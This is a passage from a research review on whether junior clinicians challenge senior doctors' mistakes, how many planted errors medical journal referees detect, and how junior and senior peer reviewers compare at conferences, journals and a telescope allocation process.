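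Many trainees also felt that the decision wasn't theirs. One who had hung the bag of blood and connected it to the patient's drip maintained that he hadn't really given a transfusion, because someone else had decided on it. In Violato and colleagues' simulation, some students stopped objecting and backed away when the doctor said that he was responsible. But 28 students challenged him anyway, and a few told him that they were responsible too. In a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, as described by JoVE, nurses who had refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. Perhaps a sense of responsibility makes people refuse, but people may also describe themselves as more responsible after refusing.

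Trainees may hesitate out of self-doubt as well as fear of the senior doctor. In a simulated obstetric emergency, trainees wondered whether they were the ones who were wrong. That is often reasonable, because the rarer a senior doctor's errors are, the more likely any one concern is to be unfounded, even for a trainee who notices most of the errors. The trainee will also learn from experience that keeping quiet usually does no harm.

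This justifies asking a question before confronting anyone, but not stopping at the question when the patient has plainly refused blood or the monitor shows that oxygen is running out.

Nurses give similar reasons for staying silent. *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* lists fear of retaliation, worry about seeming incompetent and the belief that speaking up won't change anything. It adds that nurses are more likely than other staff to recognise safety problems but less likely to raise them. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review in which East Asian nurses in hierarchical hospitals preferred formal reporting systems to speaking directly. A formal report may protect later patients, but it usually comes too late to protect the current one.

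Most of this evidence is self-reported. *Exploring Physician-Nurse Relations Through the Lens of Intersectionality* describes a survey of 125 obstetric staff, who said they were more likely to speak up when they saw greater potential for harm, and less likely if they had experienced more disruptive behaviour at work. These answers are plausible but may not predict what people do, since 31 of the 33 people who read about Dr Smith's telephone call were also sure that they would refuse.

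### Training people to speak up

*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared two kinds of training for anaesthesia trainees. Those who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received general teamwork training. This suggests that some trainees stay quiet partly because they don't know how to phrase an objection.

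Results across the wider literature are less encouraging. Jones (2021) reviewed 34 studies of attempts to get health workers to speak up and found most of them inconclusive. Many studies also measure whether people feel able to speak up rather than whether they do. In the review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, two studies found that trainees' behaviour improved, while three found only that more people felt able to speak up. *Assertiveness in Nursing* reports that courses made nurses more assertive and self-confident, but this may not change what they do when a doctor is impatient.

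The 2024 trial by Violato, Stefura and colleagues observed how fifty respiratory therapy students at two Canadian colleges responded to the doctor with the breathing tube. Some had first practised in a computer-based simulation. The practice had no significant effect on whether they successfully challenged him, but with so few students the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The difference between the colleges was much larger. The published odds ratio implies that 19 of 20 students at one college succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing this result, and learned that an instructor at the first college championed speaking up and had students practise it from the start of the course. The students may also have differed in other ways. Still, practice throughout a course plausibly prepares students to speak up under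 pressure better than a single exercise does.

Even so, students who spoke up in one situation didn't always do so in another. In a second simulation, 34 of the students watched a doctor break the rules of sterility while placing a tube in an artery. Of the 25 who had challenged the first doctor, 9 failed to challenge this one. Fifteen of the 34 stopped him only after he retrieved the tube from a rubbish bin. The trial reports a significant fall in speaking up between the simulations, but the published counts (nine students who stopped challenging and three who started) give a p-value of about 0.08 by the usual test. The second simulation was also harder in that some students may not have noticed the problem with the doctor's gloves, which only five pointed out.

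Graduates give a more positive account. In interviews for *A longitudinal study on the impact of simulation on positive deviance* (Violato, 2022), paramedics and respiratory therapists said that simulation training had continued to help them speak up after they started work. They may be right, but people who remember the training as valuable may also be more likely to credit it with helping them.

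Hospitals can also make it easier to act on objections, instead of trying to make staff braver. *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a survey of nurses, suggests that a fairer or more supportive culture may not be enough without clear reporting routes and protection from retaliation. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes one such route, for nursing staff who can't reach the responsible doctor or who think an order is unsafe. This can bring in someone who didn't make the original decision, much as arbitration does in breast screening. Nurses must still be willing to use the route. In *The ideal-reality gap*, a study of nurse managers, the researchers warn that managers who mistake a safety concern for a challenge to authority may discourage staff from raising another.

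### How often senior doctors change course

An objection protects the patient only if the doctor heeds it, but most of these experiments can't show how often doctors do. In Violato and colleagues' simulation, the actor playing the doctor had to persist whatever the student did, because if the actor had given way at the first hint, the researchers couldn't have seen how far the student would go.

In a simulation of how clinicians respond to objections, Barlow (2023) found that nurses and midwives often asked questions about the task, which made them slower to understand the speaker's concern. Doctors more readily offered reassurance and asked open questions. That is mildly encouraging for juniors who object to doctors, though a doctor can listen well and still refuse to change the plan. In other work, Barlow found that the speaker's profession or seniority, together with how well they seemed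 to adapt to the listener, influenced how listeners expected to respond. Listeners may therefore take an objection less seriously when it comes from someone junior, even if the evidence for it is the same.

Junior staff have sometimes been right but failed to change a senior colleague's decision. *Axing the totem pole*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, describes several such cases. A doctor suspected a dangerous complication in a child with chickenpox, but a senior colleague sent the child home, where the child died that night. A medical student told two surgeons that they were operating on the wrong side, but the surgeons went on to remove the healthy kidney. These cases show how bad the outcome can be, but not how common it is, because surgeons who listen and correct the mistake are rarely written about.

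In the Boston drug study, staff stopped 48% of the wrong orders, so doctors must have accepted at least about 48% of the correct objections to them. The true share is probably much higher, because staff can't have noticed and mentioned every error. But a doctor can check a drug dose in a reference book and lose little face by correcting it, so this may not apply to a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

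On the intensive care rounds described earlier, senior doctors' errors went unresolved more often than trainees' did. This may be partly because some senior doctors refused to change their minds when challenged, but the counts don't separate those cases from ones where nobody challenged them.

### Objections that are mistaken

In all of these experiments, the senior doctor was wrong by design, so a participant who objected to everything would have received the highest score without being able to tell good decisions from bad. The experiments therefore can't measure a false alarm rate, and training that raises scores on them may only make people object more often, with or without good reason.

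The researchers who interviewed Sydor's trainees looked for cases in which a strong challenge had made things worse, and found none in the interviews or the published literature. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the interviewers asked about times when trainees had felt they had to challenge a decision, and people are more likely to remember the times when they were right.

MDDUS's *Risk* suggests that more objections could do harm, because a team in which everyone expects to have a say may make critical decisions too late in a crisis. The article offers no data, but the risk presumably depends on how people object. A question takes a few seconds and lets the senior doctor explain. Some of Violato and colleagues' students instead tried to move the doctor's hands away from the patient. They were right to intervene, but the same action could have endangered the patient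 if the doctor had been about to secure the airway.

Researchers could give trainees a mix of wrong orders and unusual but correct ones, such as a high dose of morphine for a patient who is used to it, and count how often trainees challenge each kind. If the senior doctor were free to respond, the study would also show how often a mistaken objection changes a sound decision.

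## Errors planted in manuscripts sent to medical referees

Scientific referees have less reason than nurses or trainees to withhold objections. Editors ask them for criticism, and many journals hide their names from authors. If a referee's report leaves out an error, the referee probably missed it, thought it unimportant or stopped looking.

A junior referee's score means little unless we know what ordinary qualified referees find. Several medical researchers have measured this by planting errors in manuscripts and sending them to journals' own referees. None of these studies tested whether less expert referees catch more expert authors' errors, because the researchers invented the errors and didn't choose referees who knew less than the paper's authors.

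### Nine major errors in each of three papers

The largest test took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Their *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) reports the results for 607 referees, who received the papers several months apart.

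On average, referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, but by then the journal had trained two thirds of them. The untrained third found 2.13 and 2.71, so referees without training found about 24–30% of the errors in each paper.

Even this result may overstate how many errors referees usually catch. Only about half of the referees invited agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it on average than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). On the other hand, the referees knew the papers were part of a study, so some may have tried less hard than usual. A few looked up the original articles, and some of these then assumed the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and searched harder.

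Individual referees also differed a lot. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all referees had been equally good and had found each error independently of the other errors, chance would have produced a standard deviation of at most 1.4. The excess implies that a referee one standard deviation better than average would typically find about four errors, and a referee one standard deviation worse than average would find just over one. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* similarly cites the test as showing that nearly a quarter of referees found one error or none. Some of this variation presumably reflects effort rather than ability. A junior referee who found two errors, or four, would be well within the normal range.

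Two earlier tests produced similar averages. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 BMJ referees. The 221 who replied found two on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor requiring referees to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) include this experiment in their review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with ten major errors, for the referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About 200 referees reviewed it and found roughly a third of the errors on average.

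### Which errors referees found

Referees in all three BMJ papers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. Suppose a clinic gives a new treatment to everyone who arrives on an even date. The staff know in advance which treatment the next patient will get, so they can steer healthier patients towards the one they favour. This is a procedural error in this report's terms. A reader can spot it in a sentence or two of the methods section, and anyone who has learned to appraise trials knows to check for it.

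Referees did worst on errors about the context of the study, such as running a trial that earlier research had already made unnecessary. The manuscript may contain nothing that looks wrong, so the referee has to know the earlier research or find it.

But the choice of papers may have exaggerated this weakness. Schroter and colleagues deliberately used trials about medical records and communication, which any doctor could follow, and they acknowledge that these topics were outside the referees' expertise. A specialist in medical records would presumably have noticed more of the context errors, so the result is better evidence about referees working outside their field than about referees in general.

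Two smaller tests give figures for other kinds of error. In *Quality of the reviews submitted by attendees of a workshop*, 16 people reviewed a trial report with eight planted errors and found a median of three. The table combines some results from these two tests with those from the BMJ and from Baxt and colleagues' test.

| Planted error | Reviewers | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased randomisation | BMJ referees who recommended rejection | Over 60% |
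| Biased randomisation | Other BMJ referees | Under 40% |
| Randomisation procedure | Workshop participants | 50% |
| Wrong conclusion | Workshop participants | 88% |
| Conclusion that the results didn't support | Emergency medicine referees | 32% |
| Written consent from patients | Workshop participants | 50% |
| Approval by an ethics committee | Workshop participants | 43% |
| Masking (hiding who received which treatment) | Workshop participants | 31% |

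The two rows on conclusions differ widely, although their errors are described in similar terms. The very small sample of sixteen people may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that one conclusion was more blatantly wrong. We therefore can't judge how hard an error is to find from a label such as "wrong conclusion".

Errors can be hard to find even when spotting them takes no specialist knowledge. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. A reader can catch a discrepancy just by noticing that two figures or statements don't agree, but a trial report contains hundreds of numbers, and few people compare them all.

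### Referees who recommended rejection

Referees who recommended rejecting the BMJ papers found more errors, including biased randomisation, than those who didn't. Baxt and colleagues saw the same pattern in their study, where the 15 referees who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended rejection found 39%.

Comparing recommendations can't show whether referees rejected papers because of the errors they found. That is the obvious explanation, but some referees may have disliked a paper first and then looked for reasons to reject it, and careful referees may both find more errors and set a higher standard for publication.

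Experimental evidence suggests that a referee's attitude to a paper can affect how many errors they find. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 referees at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), the versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Referees were less likely to recommend the no-difference version for publication, and they found more errors in it. Since both versions contained the same errors, referees must have read the no-difference version more critically or been more willing to report what they noticed.

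Other referees stop once they have found enough to reject a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one referee recalled reviewing a paper for the BMJ that contained eight planted errors, apparently in Godlee and colleagues' test, and telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. The referee listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. That review would score at most three out of eight for errors found, although it gave the editor the right advice.

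Schroter and colleagues also suspected that some of their referees had stopped early. If so, the detection rates understate what referees could find, especially for those who recommended rejection, and the gap between those referees and the others would have been wider if everyone had kept going.

Still, early stopping can't explain all the misses. About a quarter of the untrained referees didn't recommend rejecting the second and third papers, which Schroter and colleagues considered bad enough to reject. Because those referees hadn't decided on rejection, they still had a reason to keep looking for errors.

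### Three referees instead of one

Editors usually consult more than one referee. If each referee finds 29% of the major errors and their misses are independent, three referees would together find about 64% (1 − 0.71³, by the earlier formula), or nearly six of the nine.

The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of referees find the biased randomisation, 40% find each of four other errors, and 12% find each of the remaining four. These shares are invented, but they add up to the actual average of 2.58 errors per referee. Three referees would together find 59% of the errors. They would catch the biased randomisation 88% of the time, but each of the four hardest errors only 32%.

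If the editor picks referees at random, differences in their skill don't lower this average, but they do make the outcome less predictable, since one paper may get three careful referees and another none. The average falls if the editor tends to pick people with the same background, because they overlook the same things. It can also fall if referees stop after listing the most obvious fatal flaws, because they will mostly list the same ones.

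Three referees would probably find a fatal flaw, and one is enough to reject a paper. But if the editor wants to repair the paper and publish it, a third or more of the major errors could remain after all three have reported.

### What training added

After the first BMJ paper, one group of referees attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package based on the same material, and a third received nothing. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

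| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped referees find nearly one more error in the second paper. By the third, the differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the first paper's results and for multiple comparisons.

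That may be too pessimistic. The trained referees found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, reports that trained referees found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained referees 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Only one of the trials measured error detection, and these figures match the third BMJ paper. So a benefit of about half an error probably lasted, although Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low and even the trained referees missed nearly two thirds of the major errors.

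Telling developers to look for security problems had a much larger effect in the code review experiment. Referees of a trial report already know to look for flaws in its methods, so a reminder adds less. They may lack knowledge that takes longer than a day to acquire. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that associated extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews, although people who choose such training may have been better reviewers anyway.

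About four in five of the trained referees thought the training would improve their reviews. When two editors graded the reviews of the second paper without knowing who had been trained, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Pairs of editors agreed less about quality (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than pairs of researchers did when counting the errors (0.91).

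The wider research on training referees is limited. A Cochrane review found that training had little or no effect on how editors and others judged the quality of reviews. Bruce and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, though one of the trials they reviewed randomised 150 referees and could analyse only 22. They found better evidence for adding a specialist statistical referee. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* planted ten errors in each of five published neurology papers and had trainee doctors review them. The trainees are closer to the less expert reviewers this report is about, but the pilot tested a way of teaching them and did not compare them with established referees.

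Newer evidence concerns reminding referees what a trial report should include, such as how the researchers randomised patients. The two trials of such reminders in Cochrane's review found little or no improvement in the published papers. Ramirez and colleagues (2025) tested them on 533 manuscripts. Referees who received a reminder asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten reporting items, compared with 13.1% for referees who didn't. But the changes authors made differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the two groups. Some of the extra requests may have concerned items that were already clear enough, and authors may have answered others in their reply to the editor without changing the paper.

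### Objections to sound work

None of the planted-error tests measured a false alarm rate, and neither did the speaking-up simulations. Rejection was also always the right advice in the BMJ trial, so the trained referees may have become harsher as well as better at finding errors. On the third paper, where their advantage in finding errors had shrunk, 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group.

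Real reviews show that referees sometimes make papers worse. Most of the changes that referees requested to 93 reports of randomised trials improved them, for example by clarifying how the researchers had assigned patients. But 15 requests were for analyses that the researchers hadn't planned. The more analyses a report includes, the more likely at least one will show an apparent effect by chance, which readers may mistake for a real finding.

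Authors have a strong incentive to comply with such requests. A nurse who questions an order has to persuade a doctor with more authority, but a referee can recommend that the editor reject the paper, even if the author knows far more about the subject. An author who thinks an extra analysis is misleading may add it anyway to get the paper published.

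## Junior and senior referees compared

The planted-error tests mostly used referees whom a journal already trusted, so they don't show how a student and a professor would compare on the same paper. The leading machine learning conferences offer a better comparison. They review and publish full papers, as journals do in other fields, and they have recruited many students as reviewers because submissions have grown much faster than the supply of experienced reviewers. Some medical journals also have years of data, because their editors grade the reviews they receive.

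Almost all of these comparisons use ratings of the reviews, and none counts the errors reviewers found. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* cites a test with a fictitious manuscript in which editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of known flaws each referee reported. But a group with slightly better ratings doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

### Students reviewing for ICML 2020

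The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received about 5,000 papers in 2020 and had more than 3,000 reviewers. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether students the conference would normally have turned away could review as well as its usual reviewers.

The researchers advertised at five leading American universities and gave each of 187 students and recent graduates one of 19 unpublished papers to review. They received 134 reviews, removed the scores, and judged the text. For 14 of the papers, the authors also graded the reviews they received. The researchers then invited the 52 people whose reviews impressed everyone who read them to review for the conference, and all 52 accepted. Only 12% of them met the conference's standard for self-nominated reviewers, which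 was two papers at top conferences and experience reviewing for one.

Each of the 52 reviewed about three ICML papers, and each paper also had its usual three reviewers. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers sent them examples, extra reminders and comments on common faults in their first drafts. Meta-reviewers, who are senior researchers in charge of about 20 submissions each, then gave about three quarters of the conference's reviews a score of 1 (below expectations), 2 (met expectations) or 3 (exceeded expectations). They didn't know which reviewers came from the experiment.

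| Reviewers | Average rating (1–3) | Average rating on papers that a selected student also reviewed | Average length in characters | Average first score given to papers (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 selected students | 2.26 | 2.26 | 4,759 | 3.34 |
| 2,060 whom the organisers invited, mostly for their experience | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2,953 | 3.21 |
| 952 who nominated themselves, mostly early in their careers | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2,647 | 3.35 |

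The second and third groups together averaged 2.08. The students' advantage of 0.18 is the same as raising slightly fewer than one in five reviews by one grade.

The students rated their expertise on the papers they reviewed lower than other reviewers rated theirs (2.83 against 2.98 on a four-point scale), but they were just as confident in their reviews (3.05 against 3.03). An editor weighing a junior's objection against a senior's may therefore be unable to tell from their stated confidence that the junior knows less. But the students may have had good reason to be confident, since the papers they reviewed matched their interests unusually well.

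The students were also more willing to revise their reviews. After the authors replied to the first reviews, the students updated the text of 61% of theirs, compared with 43% for the other reviewers. Withdrawing a mistaken objection at this point saves the author from having to act on it. But some students may have dropped correct objections because the author sounded more expert, and the figures don't show how often each happened.

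### Reasons for the students' higher ratings

The most obvious reason is that the researchers picked the students for writing good reviews, whereas the other reviewers weren't selected by trial review. Because nobody tried out the 82 students who weren't invited, the experiment can't show how an average student would have done. Stelmakh and colleagues say they were testing a way of recruiting and guiding novices, and they don't suggest that novices could replace experienced reviewers.

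The students also had easier conditions. They had 3.0 papers each on average, compared with 5.4 for the other reviewers. The organisers assigned the students' papers by hand, and 99% were papers the students had asked to review, compared with 88% for the others. The students may also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would do well.

The students' reviews may also have scored higher because they were longer. In the randomised trial in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, the researchers padded reviews with repetition until they were nearly three times as long. Meta-reviewers rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale, which would be about 0.13 on ICML's three-point scale. The students' reviews were about 1.7 times as long as the others, so length alone might explain about a third of their advantage. This is a rough guess, because the students' extra text presumably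 included some useful comments.

The students' advantage over experienced reviewers is also less certain than the overall result suggests. Some meta-reviewers are stricter than others, so the fairest comparison is between reviews of the same papers. In that comparison, the students led the invited reviewers by 0.12, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and reviewers from the same five universities by 0.10, with only 32 reviews in the comparison group (p = 0.43). The test also treated each review as independent, although each student wrote several, so the true p-values are probably somewhat higher.

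The experiment is decent evidence that carefully chosen and supported students can write reviews that senior researchers find about as useful as those of experienced reviewers. It is weak evidence that the students' reviews are better, and it doesn't show that the students find as many errors. Some authors in the trial round said that the students had found mistakes in their papers. Others received reviews with serious factual errors, and the selection was meant to exclude the reviewers who wrote them.

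### Newcomers whom nobody selected for their reviews

In 2016, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, asked each submission's authors to name someone willing to review. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, this supplied 36% of the reviewers, and 70% of those recruits were doctoral students. An analysis found no significant difference between the recruits and the invited reviewers in their overall scores or in how far reviewers agreed with each other. But it compared only scores, so it couldn't show whether the recruits' comments were any good.

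The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 asked meta-reviewers to rate the reviews. Authors recruited as reviewers did about as well as invited reviewers, and people reviewing for a major conference for the first time got slightly higher ratings than those who had done it before. These first-timers didn't have to write a good trial review to be chosen, so selection can't fully explain why newcomers do well.

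People may try hardest on their first reviews. That would also explain why the self-nominated reviewers at ICML, though mostly early in their careers, got the lowest ratings and wrote the shortest reviews. They had all reviewed for a top conference before, unlike most of the selected students. Being new to reviewing may therefore help more than being junior does, although the two groups differed in many other ways.

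New referees at a medical journal did about as well as its other referees. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, followed 46 new referees at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who needed only two first-author publications to qualify. Editors gave their reviews an average of 3.4 or 3.5 out of 5, depending on the group, compared with 3.6 for the journal's referees as a whole. The difference wasn't significant.

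This was a randomised trial of mentoring, so it also bears on whether the ICML students did well because of the help they received. Twenty-four of the new referees could discuss their first three reviews with a mentor from the journal's top 5%, and the other 22 had only the usual written guidance. The two groups' average ratings over those reviews differed by about 0.1. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of 0.6, which would be large, and the mentoring was light, with fewer than three contacts over the three reviews. Still, the trial gives no reason to credit mentoring for the students' ratings at ICML. Correcting the faults in their drafts before the meta-reviewers rated them may have helped more.

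### What the students got wrong

One of those faults was that many first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper. ICML hides authors' names from reviewers, so the students were probably not judging anyone's reputation. More likely, they wrote things like "the authors don't understand" instead of "the proof doesn't cover". The organisers could fix this fault of tone by asking the students to change their wording.

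A second experiment, which the researchers ran on the same students without telling them, found a more serious weakness. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 of the students reviewed papers with a short checklist on the first page. For about half of them, chosen at random, the checklist said that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. These students scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who reviewed the same papers without the notice (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

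The notice lowered the scores for quality and clarity, but its effect on originality scores was less clear. The notice didn't change how confident the students said they were, so an editor couldn't have used their confidence to tell which reviews it had influenced.

Reviewers can reasonably think less of a paper that experts have rejected, but those who defer to a mistaken rejection repeat the mistake. Second readers in breast screening could do the same when they saw that a colleague had recalled a woman for further tests.

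Even a small effect can matter, because conference decisions are often close. At ICML in 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. If a paper has three reviewers, one of them can lower its average by that much by taking off a single point.

Stelmakh and colleagues had no group of senior reviewers, so their trial can't show that students are more easily swayed. Senior people can be swayed too. In an experiment that the researchers describe, medical school faculty reviewed grant applications and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Nearly half of the faculty changed their own score, and in all but one case they moved it towards the random one. However, they may only have wanted to help the group agree, whereas the students reviewed alone.

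### Whether juniors are harsher

As the table shows, the selected students at ICML gave papers slightly higher first scores than the invited reviewers did, although this difference could easily be chance. The scores don't support the belief, held by many researchers, that students are the harshest referees. One author surveyed at a software conference, for example, worried that juniors might feel they had to be overly critical to prove themselves.

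The self-nominated reviewers provide a better test because there were far more of them. They scored papers 0.14 points higher than the invited reviewers did, a highly significant difference. Both groups judged much the same papers, because ICML normally gave each paper two invited reviewers and one self-nominated one. At NeurIPS in 2016, the recruits rated the clarity of papers slightly more harshly than invited reviewers did, but they were not harsher overall.

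The ICML students may have been kinder reviewers than students in general, because authors helped to pick them. Authors tend to like reviews that favour their work. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, they rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended accepting it, even after allowing for the quality of the reviews. Students whose checklist mentioned an earlier rejection also received fewer invitations (20 of 65, against 32 of 68), which could be chance but would fit with authors preferring kinder reviewers. None of this applies to the self-nominated reviewers, who didn't go through the trial round.

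Stelmakh and colleagues point out that juniors could still be harsher in their comments than in their scores. In the planted-error tests, the referees who recommended rejection had found the most errors, so juniors may give higher scores partly because they miss more errors.

### Age and rank of medical referees

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* has long had an editor rate every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, used these ratings to study what background makes a good referee. They surveyed 306 of the journal's regular referees, who had written 2,856 reviews in four years, about their background, including academic rank, training in statistics and critical appraisal, research grants and editorial posts.

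Almost nothing in a referee's background predicted how their reviews were rated. Professors did no better than people of lower rank, and training in critical appraisal made no significant difference. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the researchers' full model would rank the acceptable one higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For an excellent and a satisfactory review, the figure was 53%.

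The abstract lists youth, meaning ten years or less since finishing specialist training, as one of the few significant predictors in the multivariable analysis, which considers all the factors together. But the results section reports an effect of youth only in the simpler analysis, which takes one factor at a time. It reports that in the full model, working in a university hospital, reviewing grants and sitting on an editorial board predicted better reviews, and that no other kind of experience or training did. So younger referees may have done better because of something else about them, such as where they worked.

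Even in the simpler analysis, younger referees had a modest advantage. Their odds of writing an acceptable review were 1.66 times those of older referees. If 7% of the older referees' reviews were unacceptable, as in the whole sample, about 4% of the younger referees' reviews would be.

The study could easily have missed a larger effect of experience, because the journal stops using referees who regularly get poor ratings. Few people whose background makes them bad referees would therefore have been left to study. The "young" referees were also fully qualified specialists, with up to ten years' experience. We can therefore learn little about trainees from this study, but it suggests that a specialist five years out of training can review about as well as one with twenty-five.

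Callaham and Tercier summarise four earlier studies, and none of them found that senior referees did better.

| Study | Journal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stossel, 1985 | *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | High-status referees had the smallest share of good reviews and refused most often |
| Evans, 1993 | *Journal of General Internal Medicine* | Referees under 40 and those at top institutions did better; senior posts made no difference |
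| Black, 1998 | BMJ | Referees under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics did better |
| Kliewer, 2005 | *American Journal of Roentgenology* | Ratings fell with age, most sharply at 60; academic rank made no difference |

In Evans's study, referees had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top institution, were known personally to the editor and didn't know who had written the paper. Referees with none of these four characteristics had a 7% chance. But youth was only one of the four, and few referees had all of them. In Black's study, age and training together explained 2% of the variation in review quality.

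Because four studies point the same way, youth probably does help a little, but the benefit is too small to be useful for choosing referees. Nor does it show that knowing less is an advantage, since younger referees may have fewer other duties or have trained more recently in research methods. The BMJ data don't support the simplest explanation, that younger referees spend longer on each review, because the time referees said they had spent didn't predict quality.

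Comparing age groups can't show whether referees get worse over time or a new generation is better. Callaham later followed the same people over time, using reviews from 1994 to 2008 by everyone who had reviewed more than one paper for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. According to Science News' *Peer review*, the referees differed mainly in how fast their ratings fell. On average, ratings fell by about 0.04 points a year. At that rate, they would fall by 0.4 points in a decade, which is as large as the difference the BMJ researchers thought would matter to an editor. Referees presumably don't know less after ten years, so declining effort is a more likely cause than declining ability.

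The ICML trial round also suggests that publications and reviewing experience make almost no difference to who writes a good review, though the students' range of experience was narrow. The people who read the students' reviews didn't know who had published or reviewed before. Of the 52 students they chose, 77% had publications and 37% had reviewed before, compared with 72% and 36% of everyone who returned a review.

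### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Mining Software Repositories, a software engineering conference, gave most of its 2025 submissions two regular reviewers and one junior. It chose 110 juniors from 248 applicants, mostly doctoral students, and trained them. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which submitting authors, who weren't told which reviewer was the junior, rated 70% of the juniors' reviews as good or better, compared with 59% of the regular reviewers'. Of those who answered when asked which reviewer was the junior, only 16% were right.

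With 43 junior reviews and 65 regular ones, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Fewer than a fifth of the authors answered the survey. Each junior had only one paper to review, and a senior colleague could ask for improvements before the authors saw the review. The juniors gave papers an average score of 2.18 and the regular reviewers 2.26, so the juniors were at most slightly harsher. Like the ICML experiment, this is evidence about selected juniors who had support.

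The largest recent comparison comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, where junior reviewers aren't selected for their reviewing ability. Each team that applies for observing time must supply a reviewer to rank ten other teams' proposals, and many teams send a student or a postdoctoral researcher. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports 3,420 assessments by 228 reviewers of other people's written comments. The reviewers couldn't see who had written a comment or how that person had ranked the proposal. They rated 54% as high quality and 10% as low, and the proportions were similar for students, postdoctoral researchers and senior astronomers. An earlier experiment with telescope proposals concluded that graduate students seemed unable to give very useful comments, but the ALMA study is probably better evidence because its raters didn't know anyone's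 career stage.

Junior referees may write more helpful reviews, though not necessarily more accurate ones. *Measuring the developmental function of peer review* scored reports from 740 journals on how far they helped authors develop their work. In all four research areas, the most senior women scored about 6–9% lower than the most junior women. The pattern was less consistent among men. In the social sciences, men in the middle band of seniority scored no lower than the most junior men.

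Carpenter and Corvillón also checked how often two reviewers who had ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order. The reviewers agreed about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged only from 55.7% to 56.9% across all combinations of career stage, and was lowest between students and the most senior astronomers.

So students' rankings differed from senior astronomers' rankings hardly more than the senior astronomers' differed from each other. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the senior astronomers agreed so little that a student could match them without being a good judge. The study also has no independent measure of which proposals deserved the telescope time.

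## Referees and readers from outside the speciality

Most junior referees in these comparisons worked in the same field as the authors. An outsider may be a professor with a hundred publications who has never worked on the topic. Funding agencies must decide how much to rely on outsiders, because the specialists who understand a proposal best often have rivals or favourite theories in the field.

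### Grant proposals read by near and distant experts

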